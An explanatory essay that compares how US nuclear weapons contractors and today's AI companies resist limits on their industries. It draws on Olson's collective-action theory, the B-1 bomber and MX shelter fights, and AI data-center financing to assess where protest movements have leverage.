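# Industry opposition to restraint: nuclear weapons contractors and AI companies compared

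## How concentrated industries resist limits, and where protest can act

Campaigns to limit a dangerous technology meet opposition from the people who make their living from it. In the United States, opponents of nuclear weapons faced aircraft and missile makers, government laboratories, and towns that depended on weapons spending. People who now want to slow or stop artificial intelligence (AI) development face technology companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, most of it private capital. Both movements have asked for restraint, meaning any binding limit on building, testing or deploying a technology, from a cap on numbers to a full halt. Many AI campaigners ask for a pause, a temporary halt to training AI systems more capable than existing ones.

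A protest movement has leverage when it can penalise decision-makers or companies, or withhold something they need. AI protesters plausibly have less leverage than anti-nuclear campaigners had, because AI involves more money, most of that money never passes through Congress, and some of it belongs to ordinary people saving for retirement. But rich industries do lose political fights, so leverage depends on more than the size of the economic stake. It also depends on who organises and on what the companies need that other people control.

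### The two industries and their opponents

Three government-owned laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and engineer American nuclear warheads. Private companies build the bombers, missiles and submarines that carry them. The company that holds the government's contract for a weapon is the prime contractor, and it pays subcontractors to make parts. Boeing, General Dynamics, Northrop and Rockwell International were among the big prime contractors of the late Cold War. Their best-known opponent in the early 1980s was the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

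In AI, the hyperscalers are the companies that run computing centers on the largest scale, mainly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the models and rent much of their computing from the hyperscalers. Some hyperscalers also own stakes in the developers. Microsoft holds 27 percent of OpenAI, according to the Chinese business report *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (冀, 2026). Alphabet and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, which has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

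The campaigns for a pause are newer and mostly small. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) is a petition for the European Union to pause dangerous systems until companies can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. In the United States, Irreplaceable and 18 partner groups, including Women's March and a nurses' union, called a walkout for October 20, 2026 (*National Walkout to Freeze AI*). Bay Area protesters took part by rallying at OpenAI's headquarters (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*, 2026). A month earlier, about two dozen people had protested outside a business software conference, according to Torrez (2026) in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

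### Why ten firms can outweigh 100 million people

Two dozen people is a low turnout for a cause that its supporters describe as a matter of public safety. *PauseAI* (2026), a profile in the German newspaper Walsroder Zeitung, discusses why worry about AI brings so few people out to protest. The economist Mancur Olson offered a general answer in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

Olson observed that a political victory is a public good for the group that wants it, because every member benefits, including those who did nothing to bring it about. Each member therefore has a reason to free ride, or let the others do the work. The problem grows with the size of the group, because each member's share of the benefit is smaller, each contribution makes less difference, and organising everyone is harder. Olson concluded that small groups with large individual stakes tend to organise and that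 large groups tend not to, even when the large group has just as much to gain in total.

To illustrate how strong the effect is, suppose Congress is considering a limit that would cost ten firms $1 billion each and be worth $100 to each of 100 million people. Total losses and total gains would both be $10 billion. Suppose also that spending $50 million on a campaign for or against the limit would raise or lower its chance of passage by ten percentage points.

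A single firm could pay the whole $50 million and still benefit, since raising its chance of avoiding a $1 billion loss by ten percentage points is worth $100 million. If all ten firms split the cost equally, each pays $5 million for the same $100 million benefit, a twentyfold return. Ten firms are also few enough to meet in one room and see who hasn't paid.

The public could get the same return. Fifty cents from each of the 100 million people would raise $50 million, and a ten-point better chance of a $100 gain is worth $10 to each of them. But somebody has to collect the money, and each person has little reason to give. A $20 donation improves the donor's own expected gain by about four ten-thousandths of a cent, and they get the $100 even if the limit passes without their help.

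Even an AI campaigner who values the limit at $1 million, rather than $100, can expect to get back only about four cents on a $20 donation. People who spend a weekday protesting outside an AI company are mostly acting for reasons other than their own expected gain, and Olson's model doesn't predict how many such people there are.

Olson made an exception for large groups that can force their members to contribute or that offer "selective incentives," benefits that only contributors receive. Labor unions often can do both. The nurses' union on Irreplaceable's list therefore helps the campaign more than just another name would, because it already has members, staff and dues raised for other purposes.

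Later scholars qualified Olson's argument further. Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver argued in *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993) that a very large group is more likely to contain a few people willing to do a disproportionate share of the work, and that early efforts can make later ones more productive. Benjamin Schmidt, the activist profiled in the Walsroder Zeitung, is one such person, having given up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign on AI. In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), Gunnar Trumbull pointed to retirees, patients and consumers as large, scattered groups that have won a good deal from governments. He thought the public grants such groups a legitimacy it denies to companies lobbying for themselves. Olson's theory is best read as explaining who starts with the advantage.

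### The iron triangle

Organising gives an industry access to officials in Washington. In *The Politics of Defense Contracting*, the political analyst Adams (1981) explains why those officials listen by describing an "iron triangle" of contractors, the Pentagon and Congress. Each has something the others want. A military service wants a new bomber, which the contractor can design and argue for. The contractor wants the order, which the congressional committees that vote on military spending can fund. Committee members want jobs at home and help with re-election, and the contractor can provide both.

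Adams studied how the eight most powerful contractors of the day sought influence. They kept offices in Washington, gave campaign money through political action committees, hired people from government, and placed their own people on federal advisory committees. He proposed modest remedies, including stronger disclosure rules and more scrutiny of the triangle from the rest of Congress and the public. The triangle can lose, as it did when Congress let the Air Force deploy only 50 of the 200 MX missiles it had planned, although some later writers have made it sound unbeatable. CounterPunch's *Gravy train* (2021), an opinion piece, describes it as meeting and sometimes exceeding the military's requests in good times and bad.

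President Dwight Eisenhower warned of the same alliance twenty years before Adams, in his farewell address of January 1961. He told Americans to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought", by what he called the military-industrial complex (the transcript is in DocsTeach's *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address*). A company can have unsought influence over a senator whose state has one of its bomber plants, because the senator already knows what a cancellation would do there.

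AI companies don't fit the triangle well. Federal agencies buy some AI, but the government is not the main customer, and no congressional committee has to approve new data centers.

### A yearly vote and a long lease

Congress pays for a weapon in two steps, authorization and then appropriation, according to *Key Terms Related to Defense Spending*, a Senate glossary. An authorization act sets up or continues a program and states how much Congress may spend on it, but the money comes from an appropriation act.

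Congress goes through both steps, authorization and appropriation, every year. Fiscal year 2025 was the 64th in a row with a defense authorization act, which authorized $883.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The act also covers the Energy Department's nuclear weapons programs, according to the 2021 edition. The House and Senate appropriations committees work separately, each through 12 subcommittees. They respond to the president's budget request for a fiscal year that runs from October 1 to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on appropriations.

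Campaigners can therefore challenge the same weapon every year. Two bills go through two chambers, which normally gives opponents four chances a year to force a floor debate, besides whatever they can do in committee. A missile that takes ten years to build depends on about twenty bills. Even without cancelling the missile, opponents can cut the number bought, hold back a year's money, or attach a rider, a policy condition on a spending bill. The schedule also helps the contractors, who get a chance each year to win back what they lost.

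An AI data center has no such calendar. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a campus drawing 200 megawatts, a representative size for training AI, costs about $8.2 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for such projects from their operating cash flow. In 2026, capital spending at five of the largest firms is heading past $800 billion and exceeds their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

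Investors and lenders fill the gap. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a note from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a common arrangement in which a hyperscaler and outside investors set up a separate company to build or buy the data center. The investors put in part of the money, and the new company borrows the rest, often from private credit funds, which lend directly to businesses. The hyperscaler usually keeps a minority stake, signs a long lease, and may guarantee the lenders against losses. The hyperscaler's rent pays off the loan, and most of the debt stays off its books.

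One of the largest of these projects is on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank group company, is reportedly paying to build a complex there for 8 gigawatts of AI computing. OpenAI will be the tenant. Nvidia will supply the chips and is also backing a lease of about $100 billion.

Once the parties have signed the contracts, nobody has to vote for the project again, and stopping it gets expensive. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Federal Reserve has counted more than $1 trillion in leases that seven large firms have signed but that haven't started yet. The Fed found another $2 trillion or more in guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a company owes the money even if it never uses what it ordered. Opponents of the MX missile could lose one year and try again on the same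 bill the next, but once a data center has a signed lease and a closed loan, its opponents have to look for another way to stop it.

### Jobs in a district, savings in a fund

People often say that "everyone" has a stake in each industry. For weapons, that usually means jobs and contracts are spread across many electoral districts; the B-1 bomber had contracts in 48 states. For AI, it often means ownership is spread across many shareholders and savers. Widely spread jobs and contracts have very different political effects from widely spread ownership.

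Workers at a bomber plant know they could lose their whole salary if the bomber is cancelled. Because they work in one place, they share a member of Congress, and probably a union and a mayor. Their employer can tell that member exactly how many constituents would lose their jobs. An industry with contracts in many districts therefore has many small, well-organised groups of workers, each with its own legislator.

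AI's ownership has spread at least as widely. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve lists mutual funds, pension funds, insurers and banks among those who could lose money if the boom reverses. Lichtenberg adds that high-yield bond funds and life insurers hold some of the riskier slices of data center debt. A great many ordinary people have money in these institutions.

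Those people look like the 100 million in Olson's example. A saver with $100,000 in a pension fund that has put 3 percent of its money into AI debt would lose $600 if that debt fell by a fifth, and might never find out why. Savers like this have no workplace or district in common. Many don't know what they own, and even regulators have trouble finding out. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has warned that in these arrangements "it is hard to know where risk resides". A saver who finds out and controls the account can sell more easily than lobby. So although wide ownership gives many people a reason to dislike a pause, it gives them little reason to organise against one.

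There are two complications. Pension trustees, insurers and fund managers are few and hold large stakes, so they could organise in a way their clients can't. And wide ownership could protect the industry without any lobbying, through the "unsought" influence that Eisenhower described. Lichtenberg reports that Federal Reserve staff have started to model AI scenarios, including one in which AI disappoints. Officials already worried about a fall in AI investment may hesitate to cause one.

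### Where protest can act

Protesters have four main ways to restrict something the companies need, and one is through public money. A legislature can refuse to pay for a weapon. It doesn't pay for most AI data centers, but it can withdraw the tax breaks that make them cheaper.

Protesters can also act at the site of a missile base or data center, where residents can fight over land, water, power and permits. Olson's reasoning is more favorable to protesters here, because the neighbors are also a small group with a lot to lose. Delay can hurt the financing too. Van Nieuwerburgh counts late construction and slow access to power among the risks to the loans behind these projects.

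Movements and companies can both use elections to reward or punish the people who write the rules. In 2026, AI money went into super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate with them.

The last opening for protest is a split among the companies. The ten firms in Olson's example act together because the limit hurts each of them equally. A firm that expects a limit to hurt its rivals more may accept it or even lobby for it, giving campaigners an ally with money and a Washington office.

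## The B-1 bomber: contracts in 48 states

The Air Force wanted the B-1 to replace the B-52, which had carried American nuclear weapons since the 1950s. Crews would fly it into the Soviet Union at very low altitude, where radar has trouble telling a plane from the ground, and drop nuclear bombs on fixed targets. The Pentagon awarded contracts for the airframe and engines in June 1970, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate* (1980). Rockwell International was the prime contractor. By August 1975 the Air Force expected the program to cost about $17 billion. A Department of Defense monograph on weapons decisions lists it as the most expensive of about a dozen programs whose costs the Air Force was tracking, ahead of the F-111 at $12.7 billion.

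Critics of the B-1 thought older planes could do its job by firing cruise missiles from outside Soviet defenses. At first they lost badly in Congress. In 1974 the House voted 309 to 94 against canceling the bomber, and Senator George McGovern found only 31 votes for halving its development funds. But the Senate Armed Services Committee had cut $100 million from the program in 1973 to show its unhappiness with the management, and the Air Force and Rockwell were worried. *The Chesapeake Bay Goose Hunt, the Beautiful Secretary*, by the journalist Nick Kotz, describes how they responded.

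### Turning subcontracts into votes

Contractors could once rely on a few powerful committee chairmen, mostly Southern conservatives who were generous to the military. Reformers in the Democratic Party weakened the chairmen in the first half of the 1970s, and in January 1975 they ousted several, including F. Edward Hébert of the House Armed Services Committee. Contractors now needed the votes of many more ordinary members, who wanted contracts and bases for their constituents.

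Rockwell's B-1 bomber eventually provided work for 5,200 companies in 48 states. While Congress debated the 1975 defense budget, a small group of Air Force officers and Rockwell officials met at the Pentagon to plan how to use those companies to win support in Congress. They went through the members one by one, looking for the person most likely to persuade each of them.

The B-1's supporters chose Jack Kelly, a retired Air Force colonel and Avco lobbyist, to approach Howard Baker, a Republican senator from Tennessee. Avco had a subcontract worth up to $1 billion to build the B-1's wings in Nashville, and its officials were also lobbying the rest of Tennessee's delegation. For another member, the supporters might choose the president of the United Automobile Workers or the president of the United States.

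The group kept tally sheets that showed how all 100 senators and 435 representatives had voted on the bomber and how they would probably vote next. It concentrated on the uncommitted members. It wrote the lobbying assignments in code in case opponents got hold of the sheets. Federal law forbids executive branch officials, including military officers, to lobby Congress, but Kotz thinks the officers ignored it.

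Kotz doesn't portray the bomber's supporters as villains, though. In *A Crash Before Takeoff*, a review of his book on the B-1, Summers (1988) quotes him calling the military-industrial complex "a community of interests, backgrounds, professions and ideologies". Most of its members believed the country needed the bomber, which makes the effect of the contracts hard to judge, even for someone inside the meetings. Kotz shows how hard the coalition worked, but a senator who already wanted a new bomber might have voted for it without hearing from Avco.

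### The campaign against the bomber

Two religious organizations led the opposition to the B-1. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker group, and Clergy and Laity Concerned, which grew out of protest against the Vietnam War, started the Stop the B-1 Bomber campaign in the fall of 1973. According to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *National Peace Conversion Campaign Collected Records*, they wanted the government to spend the bomber's budget on civilian goods and services.

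The campaigners' case against the B-1 was partly military. In March 1974, The Harvard Crimson's *Nationwide Group Opposes Funding for B-1* reported one campaigner's argument that the B-52s could keep flying for another 20 years and that missiles had made bombers obsolete. He also feared that the Air Force would use the B-1 in another war like Vietnam. Rockwell countered in its publicity material by quoting the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who warned of a "serious and perhaps fatal imbalance" without the B-1. The B-52s outlasted the campaigner's 20-year estimate by decades.

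The B-1's opponents could not match the influence of 5,200 companies in Congress, but they could lobby a presidential candidate. Gordon Adams, who published his account of the iron triangle in 1981, was a peace movement lobbyist in 1977. In Responsible Statecraft's *When Carter killed the B-1 Bomber*, he recalls that opponents got a commitment against the plane into the 1976 Democratic platform and kept reminding Jimmy Carter of it. Carter himself told the platform committee that the B-1 would waste taxpayers' money.

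After Carter won, the campaigners expected the Pentagon and its contractors to press him to change his mind. On December 18, 1976, about sixty Quakers held a ten-hour vigil near his house in Plains, Georgia. Carter shook hands with each of them, and his mother joined for the last hour. In February, campaigners held more than 165 demonstrations around the country on a single day. An organizer of the vigil, who describes these events in the American Friends Service Committee's *I was a Staff Member*, claims only a partial influence on Carter's decision.

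The opponents had also gained some time. Contractors had a habit of spending money before Congress provided it. In January 1975 a senator complained that they were spending more than Congress had provided for the year and expecting the next year's money to cover it, according to the Department of Defense monograph. For fiscal 1977, Congress put a rider on the B-1's production money that held the government's commitment to $87 million a month until February 1, after the new president had taken office. The Air Force then wrote contracts that let it limit what the government owed month by month through June, as Air Force Secretary Thomas Reed explained when he announced them (*Statement by Honorable Thomas C. Reed*, 1976). Because of these limits, Carter could still cancel production fairly cheaply.

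### Carter's cancellation and Reagan's revival

By the time Carter had to decide on the B-1, he had little time left to cancel it at a limited cost. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, his national security adviser, Brzezinski, pointed out that the contract capped the government's liability only until June 30, after which a court might have to decide how much the government owed. He warned that "the political and economic costs of terminating the program are rapidly increasing" and leaned toward a delay. Two days before the deadline, the House voted for production, according to *Tuesday June 28, 1977* (1977), a news digest from Ultimate70s.

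On June 30 Carter cancelled production anyway. The Air Force had asked for 244 planes, and according to Time's *Carter's Big Decision*, about 40,000 people were already working on the program. Rockwell's managers had put champagne on ice. The head of the company's B-1 division called the news "a great surprise and deep shock".

The campaigners probably couldn't have persuaded Carter to cancel the B-1 if he had had no alternative weapon to announce. Carter denied that his campaign statements had governed the decision, according to The Michigan Daily's *Carter halts B-1 production* (1977). He cited his faith in the cruise missile, the remaining usefulness of the B-52 and the B-1's expense. Each B-1 would cost more than $100 million, while a cruise missile cost less than $1 million. Time reported that Defense Secretary Harold Brown said the bomber would have been more attractive at a 30 percent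 lower price. But the campaign had given Carter a public position to keep when almost everyone in Washington expected him to compromise and buy at least a few planes.

Adams gives more weight to the Air Force, which he thinks cared more about its new F-15 and F-16 fighters and didn't lobby the White House hard for the bomber. He remembers uniformed Air Force lobbyists standing across from him at the door of the House, also urging members to end production. But Carter had already made his decision by then, and the Heritage Foundation reports that many officers disagreed in private, though the Air Force went along in public. The general in charge of the bomber force had earlier written to Senator Barry Goldwater that no comparable system could do the B-1's job.

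Congress still had to agree, and it did so narrowly. Adams recalls a House vote of 202 to 199 in Carter's favor. Taking back money from earlier budgets was a separate fight. In July, Carter (1977) asked Congress in *Budget Rescissions Message to the Congress* to cancel $462 million that it had already appropriated for B-1 production. He was still pressing in late September, when he warned in *Defense Appropriations Letters to the Speaker of the House* that the government might waste over half a billion dollars on unneeded B-1s and Minuteman III missiles.

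Research on the B-1 also continued, with Carter's agreement. On July 19 the Senate voted 71 to 27 against cutting $200 million from that research, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 306* (1977). Lance (1977), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Office of Management and Budget (Lance)*, advised Carter to support development at the lowest level that would keep production possible. The Air Force eventually got four test planes, and Rockwell had a design it could keep selling.

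Rockwell got another hearing in less than three years. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the House Armed Services Committee proposed $600 million for a Rockwell plane derived from the B-1, which would carry cruise missiles. Jack Edwards, an Alabama Republican, objected that the Air Force neither needed nor wanted the plane. The House voted 297 to 119 against his attempt to cut the first $200 million, the Heritage Foundation reports. The Senate disagreed with the House, and the two chambers compromised by ordering the Pentagon to develop a bomber that could enter service by 1987. That deadline effectively ruled out the new stealth bomber, which would be much harder for radar to detect but was still years from being ready.

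Ronald Reagan made the B-1 a campaign issue in 1980, and on October 2, 1981, he ordered 100 of a modified version. Congress could have blocked the money by passing resolutions of disapproval in both chambers by November 18, but it didn't. In *Bomber Options for Replacing B-52s*, a briefing for Congress, Mitchell (1981) writes that two economic arguments had kept support for the plane alive. One was that the country could get some use out of the $5 billion to $6 billion it had already spent on research, and the other was that companies could regain the work they had lost in 1977. Mitchell also expected the revived program to be hard to cut, because any cut might look like a repeat of Carter's decision.

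Rockwell was due to deliver the last of the 100 planes in the spring of 1988. The program had cost $28 billion, more than the $24 billion the Pentagon had once expected to pay for 244, although inflation and the redesign account for some of the difference. Carter's decision to stop production held for four years, and the Air Force never got the other 144 bombers. He didn't need the agreement of any of the 5,200 companies because the government was the bomber's only customer, which also allowed his successor to restart production. AI data centers have no single customer with that power.

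### Did the contracts win votes?

Political scientists have tested the assumption, held by Rockwell and the Air Force, that contracts in a state help win its legislators' votes. In *Economic Benefit, Ideology, and Senate Voting on the B-1 Bomber* (1985), Richard Fleisher found that senators' general ideology explained their votes better than the B-1 money going to their states. Most studies of defense votes have reached a similar conclusion.

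Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, studied House votes on the fiscal 1982 defense budget, which included money to restart the B-1. He used 108 districts where a 1980 survey had asked people, on a seven-point scale, whether defense spending should go up or down. From three votes in late 1981, he estimated how large a defense budget each representative wanted, then compared those estimates with district opinion, Pentagon spending and federal taxes per person in the state, the member's party and Reagan's local popularity.

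Pentagon money mattered, but less than district opinion. An extra $1,000 per person in a state was associated with a preference for a defense budget $7.7 billion larger, out of a total of about $200 billion. The typical difference between states (one standard deviation) was only $259 per person, which corresponded to about $2 billion in the preferred budget. A typical difference in district opinion corresponded to about $6 billion. Pentagon money also seems to have increased voters' own support for defense spending, and including that effect would add roughly $1 billion to the $2 billion. These figures are rough, because the main estimates are only a little over twice their margins of statistical error.

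Public opinion had a larger effect on the total defense budget. In 107 of the 108 districts, people on average wanted more defense spending, and Bartels attributes about $16 billion of that year's budget to their views, nearly all of the increase after inflation. Representatives in safe seats responded almost as strongly as those in close ones. The influence of public opinion also fits the history of the B-1 quite well. Carter cancelled the bomber after several years of antimilitary feeling, and Reagan revived it after events in Iran and Afghanistan had reversed public opinion.

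Bartels admits that his measure of economic interest is crude. It covers everything the Pentagon spent in a state, including soldiers' pay, so it can't isolate the effect of a wing contract in Nashville. Fordham (2008), in *Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues*, objects more broadly that earlier researchers counted only the money constituents made by supplying the military and left out their economic stake in what the military was for. A state with many exporters, for example, might gain from American power abroad without building any weapons. Fordham tested this wider definition on major Senate votes from 1947 to 2000 and disputes the usual finding that constituents' economic interests have little effect. He also points out that the influence of ideology on these votes changed greatly over the period, so a result from one decade may not hold in another.

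Better data on contracts wouldn't settle whether they change votes, because contractors choose where the work goes. Suppose Rockwell gives a subcontract to a company in the district of a representative who already supports the bomber. The data will show a correlation between the contract and the vote even though the contract changed nothing. Studies can also underestimate the effect of contracts. A town that depends on weapons work may elect a hawk, and a study that controls for the hawk's ideology will then attribute some of the contract's effect to ideology.

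Spreading the work across 48 states causes a different problem, because 96 of the 100 senators had at least one contract at home and only four are left for comparison. Researchers can compare senators whose states had large contracts with those whose states had small ones, but that misses any effect the contracts had on everyone. If the contracts made every member five percentage points more likely to support the bomber, they could easily decide a close vote, yet a comparison between members would find no effect.

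The events of 1977 provide another test of the contracts' influence, because the contracts were in the same places before and after Carter's announcement. The House supported production on June 28 and then, by three votes, supported the cancellation. Air Force Magazine (1977), which supported the bomber, estimated that for every supporter in Congress who was still willing to fight, at least two marginal ones "breathed mighty sighs of relief" at getting off the hook. Many members apparently hadn't wanted to be responsible for canceling a plane that employed their constituents, but didn't mind much if the president did it. If so, the contracts had won Rockwell many votes that it couldn't count on once the president took the blame.

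### The B-21's suppliers

The supplier list for the B-21, the Air Force's newest bomber, looks similar to the B-1's. Northrop Grumman won the B-21 contract in October 2015. The following year the Air Force named seven companies that would make parts, but it kept most of the program secret and gave few details of what each would do. *Business as Usual Building a New Bomber*, published by POGO, a group that monitors military spending, matched the companies with their probable plants and the members of Congress who represented them. Each company had at least one of these legislators on a committee that authorizes or funds weapons.

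| Supplier | Plant or headquarters | Legislators on relevant committees |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | New Hampshire | Senators Shaheen and Ayotte |
| GKN Aerospace | St. Louis, Missouri | Senators McCaskill and Blunt |
| Janicki Industries | Washington and Utah | Senator Murray, Representative Larsen |
| Orbital ATK | Dayton, Ohio | Representative Turner |
| Rockwell Collins | Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Senator Ernst |
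| Spirit AeroSystems | Wichita, Kansas | Senator Moran |
| Pratt & Whitney | East Hartford, Connecticut | Senators Blumenthal and Murphy |

POGO treats this as "political engineering", former Pentagon analyst Franklin Spinney's term for spreading subcontracts so that members of Congress can't cancel a weapon without hurting their own voters. The trade press takes the practice for granted. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the industry as picking subcontractors for political advantage.

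The table is weaker evidence than it looks, though. These committees have dozens of members between them, and legislators from places with aerospace plants have good reason to seek seats on them. Northrop could have chosen its suppliers purely for their skill and still ended up with a similar list.

The competition for the contract also gives some reason for doubt. Northrop had given campaign money to 224 key members of Congress, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *New strategic bomber contract awarded after millions of dollars' worth of lobbying* (2015). But its rivals, Boeing and Lockheed Martin, were bidding together and appeared to have more influence. Three months before they lost, Roll Call's *Bomber Must Fly Through Enemy Airspace on Capitol Hill* (2015) credited them with more subcontractors, larger campaign contributions and more spending on lobbying. Northrop's experience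 with the B-2, the earlier stealth bomber, probably mattered more than its political influence.

A wide network of suppliers may protect a weapon better once production has started, as Mitchell expected of the B-1. The Air Force plans to buy 100 B-21s, and the general in charge of its nuclear bombers wants 145, according to Responsible Statecraft's *When 100 new B-21 bombers just isn't enough*.

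## Local opposition to weapons sites: the MX shelters and Rocky Flats

Rockwell could build the B-1 where people already made aircraft and wanted the work, but the MX, a long-range missile with ten nuclear warheads, needed an enormous amount of new land. In September 1979 President Carter announced a plan to hide 200 of the missiles in desert valleys, and the Air Force preferred Nevada and Utah. Many residents there supported the missile but did not want it near them.

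### Hiding 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters

The Pentagon expected that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American missiles in their underground silos, so it planned to hide missiles among many shelters. GAO's *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the plan. Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 concrete shelters, about a mile apart. The missile would sit in one shelter and convincing dummies in the other 22, and a 201-foot vehicle would shuffle them from time to time. Pomeroy (2006), in *Echoes That Never Were*, a history of mobile missiles, adds that the crews had to behave the same way whether moving a missile or a dummy.

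Pomeroy also writes that the Soviets preferred to aim two warheads at each shelter. They would therefore have needed 9,200 warheads to be sure of destroying all 200 missiles, compared with 400 if the missiles had been in ordinary silos. They would have used 46 warheads to destroy each missile, which carried only ten.

The scheme was vulnerable to spying and to a Soviet buildup. If spies found the right shelter in half of the clusters, the number of targets would fall from 4,600 to 2,400. The Soviets could also build more warheads. The SALT II arms treaty would have limited them, but the Senate never approved it. GAO estimated that building the system and running it until 2000 would cost about $34 billion in 1978 dollars. The Air Force estimated that coping with a moderate Soviet buildup outside the treaty would cost another $13 billion to $31 billion in 1980 dollars.

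People in Nevada and Utah had more immediate worries about how much land the military would close. The shelters and their 9,000 miles of road would be spread over an area about the size of Pennsylvania. The Air Force said it would fence only 33 square miles, but one economist expected it to fence 25,000, according to the American Historical Association (2022). The Air Force's figure was right only if the missiles' locations stayed secret. Pomeroy points out that the Air Force might have had to close thousands of square miles if it needed to keep spies and their sensors away from the shelters. Connie Simkins, from the small town of Pioche, Nevada, said the military had made a similar promise about a nearby bombing range 25 years earlier and hadn't kept it.

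The Air Force estimated that construction would take up to 570,000 acre-feet of water, enough to cover that many acres one foot deep. In its *MX Siting Investigation* (1981), the Air Force's contractor Ertec Western found enough unclaimed groundwater in most of the valleys and expected no significant harm in any of them. But in ten valleys, users already had rights to more water than nature replaced each year, or the state had closed the basin for that reason. The Air Force needed special permission from state engineers in those valleys, because Carter had promised that it would obey state water law.

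The Air Force also expected to need 15,000 to 25,000 construction workers on site, while the number estimated in other studies was 40,000. Residents of Beaver County, Utah, which had fewer than 5,000 people, were considering forecasts of 12,000 to 105,000, according to Bradley in *The MX Missile Project*.

### Ranchers, Western Shoshone and the Mormon Church

Local politicians supported the plan at first because of the jobs, according to EBSCO's short history. Howard Cannon, a Democratic senator from Nevada, welcomed the "infusion of jobs and capital spending". But the shelters threatened the livelihoods of the ranchers who grazed cattle and sheep on this land. Many of them belonged to the Sagebrush Rebellion, a loose movement against federal control of western land, and had voted for Ronald Reagan.

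The Western Shoshone had an older claim to the same valleys. In October 1979 the Western Shoshone Sacred Lands Association sued the United States, arguing that the plan violated the Treaty of Ruby Valley, which their ancestors signed in 1863. The Sierra Club, Friends of the Earth and the Audubon Society also joined the opposition, as one opponent recalled in an interview with WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster.

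High Country News, which covers the American West, describes the Great Basin MX Alliance as a coalition of environmentalists, ranchers, miners, academics and state officials. These groups did not usually get along, and some members put up with a rancher's racist talk to keep the coalition together. They could work together without agreeing on much because the shelters threatened all of them and would make everyone living nearby a target. According to Utah Humanities' *Citizen Activists Derail MX Missile System*, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told residents, "We're sorry that someone has to be the bull's-eye, but you're it!"

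The opposition gained its most powerful member on May 5, 1981, when the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints issued its *First Presidency Statement on Basing of MX Missile*. Barnes's *My Dad Moved the Mormon Church on Nukes* describes how a Mormon attorney had quietly lobbied the church's leaders. In the statement, the leaders condemned the arms race in general and objected to this site. They warned that the shelters might invite a first strike, that one part of the country would bear most of the deaths, and that the project would strain the water supply and bring in tens of thousands of temporary workers. They also predicted that, with billions of dollars at stake, people would exaggerate the economic benefits.

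Like the unions in Olson's account, the church was already organised. About 70 percent of Utah's people were Mormons, as were the governor and all four of the state's members of Congress, according to Time's *Mormon leaders protest*. Governor Scott Matheson, who already opposed the shelters, thought the president would find the church's statement hard to ignore.

### Why Reagan dropped the shelters

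Reagan had attacked Carter's shelters during the 1980 campaign, but his own proposal also involved hiding missiles among a larger number of silos. Pomeroy describes a plan in which ten missiles would share 230 vertical silos in each of twenty large valleys, or 23 silos per missile, the same ratio as in Carter's plan. So in 1980 Reagan apparently didn't think hiding missiles was hopeless.

By the spring of 1981 the Reagan administration had doubts about the shelter plan. That March, according to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger asked a panel led by the physicist Charles Townes to review the options for basing the missile. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing*, a study for Congress published that September, found five feasible options that offered reasonable prospects of surviving an attack. All of them had serious risks, high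 costs or other large drawbacks, and none was likely to protect the MX much before 1990.

On October 2, Reagan (1981) announced that he was giving up the shelters and would put a limited number of MX missiles in existing silos. He said the shelters would be "just as vulnerable" as the silos, because the Soviets could add missiles faster than the United States could add shelters, and just as cheaply. GAO had made much the same point in February. The objection was serious, especially for Reagan, because he opposed the treaty that would have limited Soviet warheads.

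But it was a strange argument for moving the missiles into silos. A reporter asked why they would be any safer in holes whose location the Soviets presumably already knew. Reagan replied that the Air Force would harden the silos, which would gain some time. When another reporter asked whether the Mormon Church and his friend Paul Laxalt, a Republican senator from Nevada, had influenced him, Reagan said Laxalt hadn't persuaded him.

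His denial is weak evidence, since few presidents would admit to moving nuclear missiles to please a friend. Laxalt and Jake Garn, a Republican senator from Utah, had been pressing the issue since before Reagan took office, when they asked for Senate hearings on where to put the missile. They had a reportedly bitter meeting with Reagan two weeks before his announcement, according to the American Historical Association. A year later, Reagan (1982) gave a different explanation. He said hiding missiles was "a fundamentally sound" idea, but the plans had grown to $40 billion to $50 billion, and the burden on westerners in water, land and social disruption "seemed unreasonable".

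The strategic problem probably explains why the shelters had so few defenders outside the Air Force. It can't explain the choice of silos, which had the same problem. But the silos were cheaper and needed no new land, water rights or permission from Utah. Weinberger had complained of being "snarled in a lawsuit over each silo shelter." Local opponents probably couldn't have beaten a plan that the president's own experts believed in. The shelter plan was seriously flawed and expensive, and its critics included his closest friend in the Senate, so he had little reason to fight for it.

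The church's influence is harder to judge. Barnes calls the lobbying of its leaders a "linchpin moment", but by the time they issued their statement, Reagan had already rejected Carter's version of the plan and the Townes panel was at work. The statement may have mattered most by making it very hard for Reagan to change his mind.

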